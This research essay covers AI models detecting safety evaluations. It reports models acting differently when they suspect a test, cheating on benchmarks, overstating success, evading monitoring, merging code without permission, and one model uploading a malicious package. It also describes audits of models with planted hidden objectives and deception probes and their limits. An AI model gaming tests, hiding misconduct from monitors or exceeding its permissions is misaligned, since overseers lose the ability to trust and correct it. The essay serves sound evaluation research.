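Newer models detect tests more often. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises a 3 December 2026 report in The Decoder on OpenAI's view that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers the evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

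To produce Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The score reached the upper range in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the alignment results would still hold if suspicion made the model slightly more polite in 43% of audits, but they might not if it stopped the model from lying in even a few.

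Experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested come closer to an answer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work in which removing signs of test awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and inserting them made it rarer. Hobbhahn also explains that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. In one such intervention, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, spoken mentions of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The exact rates are uncertain because suppressing a feature may affect more than the model's suspicion, but the original 0% was clearly too reassuring.

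OpenAI has since found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true aim changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false aim changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

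An outside test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line tells the model both that it is being tested and that the test concerns its behaviour, which is close to revealing the aim, so the two results may well agree. The work covers one scenario, and the author calls it very tentative.

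A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make it dangerous. Of the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic reviewed in July, the one that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic points out that it had clear evidence it was on the real internet. A tester who saw the same conduct in an actual simulation might have dismissed it as a result of the unrealistic setting.

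### Does an unannounced test escape the problem?

A developer that knows the test can train towards it, deliberately or by accident, and a model can read about any test that has been public for long enough. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a published test of whether models can find obscure facts on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Planning that test years ago does not make its results stronger evidence, and a new held-out test would have been more severe.

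Tests chosen after training can also draw on failures that nobody foresaw. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI found that when models improved on these tests, they also behaved more safely in real use. Few planned tests have such evidence behind them, but the company also changed the model's training and monitoring, so the tests were not solely responsible for the improvement.

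A model cannot have been trained on a new test, but it may still recognise that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 could not have memorised every scenario in the unfinished benchmark that peralice's group ran, yet its average cheating rate was only about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Nearly all its cheating came from two scenarios. When peralice then gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated. One task cannot establish a rate, but Fable 5.2 may have rarely cheated on the benchmark because it recognised that the scenarios were designed to tempt it.

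*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a cautious model with hidden bad aims that treats every situation as a test until it is certain that it is in real use. Surprise tests would not help against such a model, because it does not need to recognise a test to behave well on it. The paper suggests making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never certain. Nobody has rigorously measured how well models can recognise real use, so it is hard to say how close current models are to this strategy.

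Models have less reason to suspect a test in ordinary use than in any constructed scenario, because the tasks are real. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. Some agents merged code without permission or claimed approval that a reviewing agent had never given. Models also seem to think about oversight much less in ordinary use than in tests. In samples of its own traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, although the models' written reasoning may not include all of it. However, these data are available only after release and may not cover very rare situations.

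A fresh test therefore has an advantage, but testers can lose it by reporting only some of the scenarios they wrote. Selection can also exaggerate a problem instead of hiding it. Because the runs were expensive, peralice measured only the one prompt change that had looked most telling in earlier work. Peralice acknowledges this in the post, so readers know to expect smaller effects from other changes. Investigators who follow leads, as Cotra wants them to, can prove that a model sometimes lies, but they can't determine how often it does.

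Testers can decide in advance how they will select scenarios without choosing the scenarios themselves. Before a model finishes training, an outside body could commit to drawing 200 tasks at random from the following month's real work. It could also write down how it will turn them into tests, who will score them, and what rate of misbehaviour would count against the developer. Nobody can train on the tasks because they do not exist yet, and the testers cannot drop those with embarrassing results. Cam (2026) goes further in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* and proposes filtering details of tests and oversight out of the text that models learn from. Cam is now working on experiments, and says the proposal rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

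A late test can provide this kind of evidence only once. If OpenAI trains a model until it passes tests built from last month's incidents, passing is no longer much evidence of how it will behave next month. Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry that this cycle may select for models that avoid only the misconduct people catch. The developer can set aside a random sample of the incidents before training resumes and use them for the final check.

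### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

If auditors find nothing wrong with a model, a reader needs to know how often they would have missed a real flaw. Researchers can estimate this by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They can't use an ordinary model because nobody knows which flaws it has.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden aim after training. They gave a model documents describing imaginary faults in the programs that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that its training had not rewarded. Four teams then investigated it without knowing about the hidden aim. Three found it, using methods that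 included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team, which could send the model questions but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

With only four teams, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Comparing the teams' access is more informative, though that comparison also depends on a single failure. Outsiders who test a model after release usually have the same kind of access as the fourth team.

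To interpret a clean audit, we also need to know how often auditors report flaws that aren't there, so some of the audited models must have nothing planted in them. Suppose audits find a planted flaw 75% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of sound models. A flawed model then gets a clean audit 25% of the time and a sound model 90% of the time, so a clean audit is about 0.28 times as likely if the model is flawed as if it is sound. A reader who had put the chance of a flaw at 20% would lower it to about 6.5% after a clean audit.

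This calculation carries over to an ordinary model only if its flaws are as easy to find as the planted one. The planted aim came from documents that described it, and auditors with the training data could find those documents. A tendency that emerges by accident may not leave such explicit evidence. The teams were also examining a model that certainly had a flaw, and they might have given up sooner if most of the models they saw had been sound. Planting subtler flaws would help, but someone has to train these models before the audit starts and keep the flaws secret from the auditors. A company that decides to do this after releasing a model can still use the results to judge its auditors' methods, provided the auditors apply the same methods to the released model.

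### Checking a detector of hidden deception

An internal detector, or probe, looks for deception in the model's own activity instead of its words. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, **x**. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that honest examples get low scores and deceptive ones high scores. With thousands of weights, a probe can easily overfit, so its developers have to check it on different examples.

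In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3, using simple material such as pairs of instructions to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which the model hides insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

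These are excellent results for examples the probe had never seen, but the researchers concluded that it was not yet a robust defence. In the archive of 50,000 transcripts with 50 cases of deception, those rates would give about 48 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The researchers knew which answers were deceptive because they had set up the situations to produce them. A model that deceives for its own reasons may have different internal activations. The probe's weights fit only one model, so each new model needs a new probe and a new check. A probe that a developer uses in training may also stop working, as the chain of thought did in Google's run.

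The check needs examples that people have labelled correctly, and for hidden reasoning the best source of labels is reasoning that the model still writes down. OpenAI is using its current models' open remarks about graders and tests to validate possible detectors while those remarks are still legible. If a probe reliably detects when the early version of o3 is thinking about the grader, on tasks not used to build the probe, it might help show whether the later version had become honest about its readings or had only stopped writing such remarks. OpenAI can try this because it kept the early version. A developer that waits until its models no longer write these remarks will not have the labels to check a detector against.
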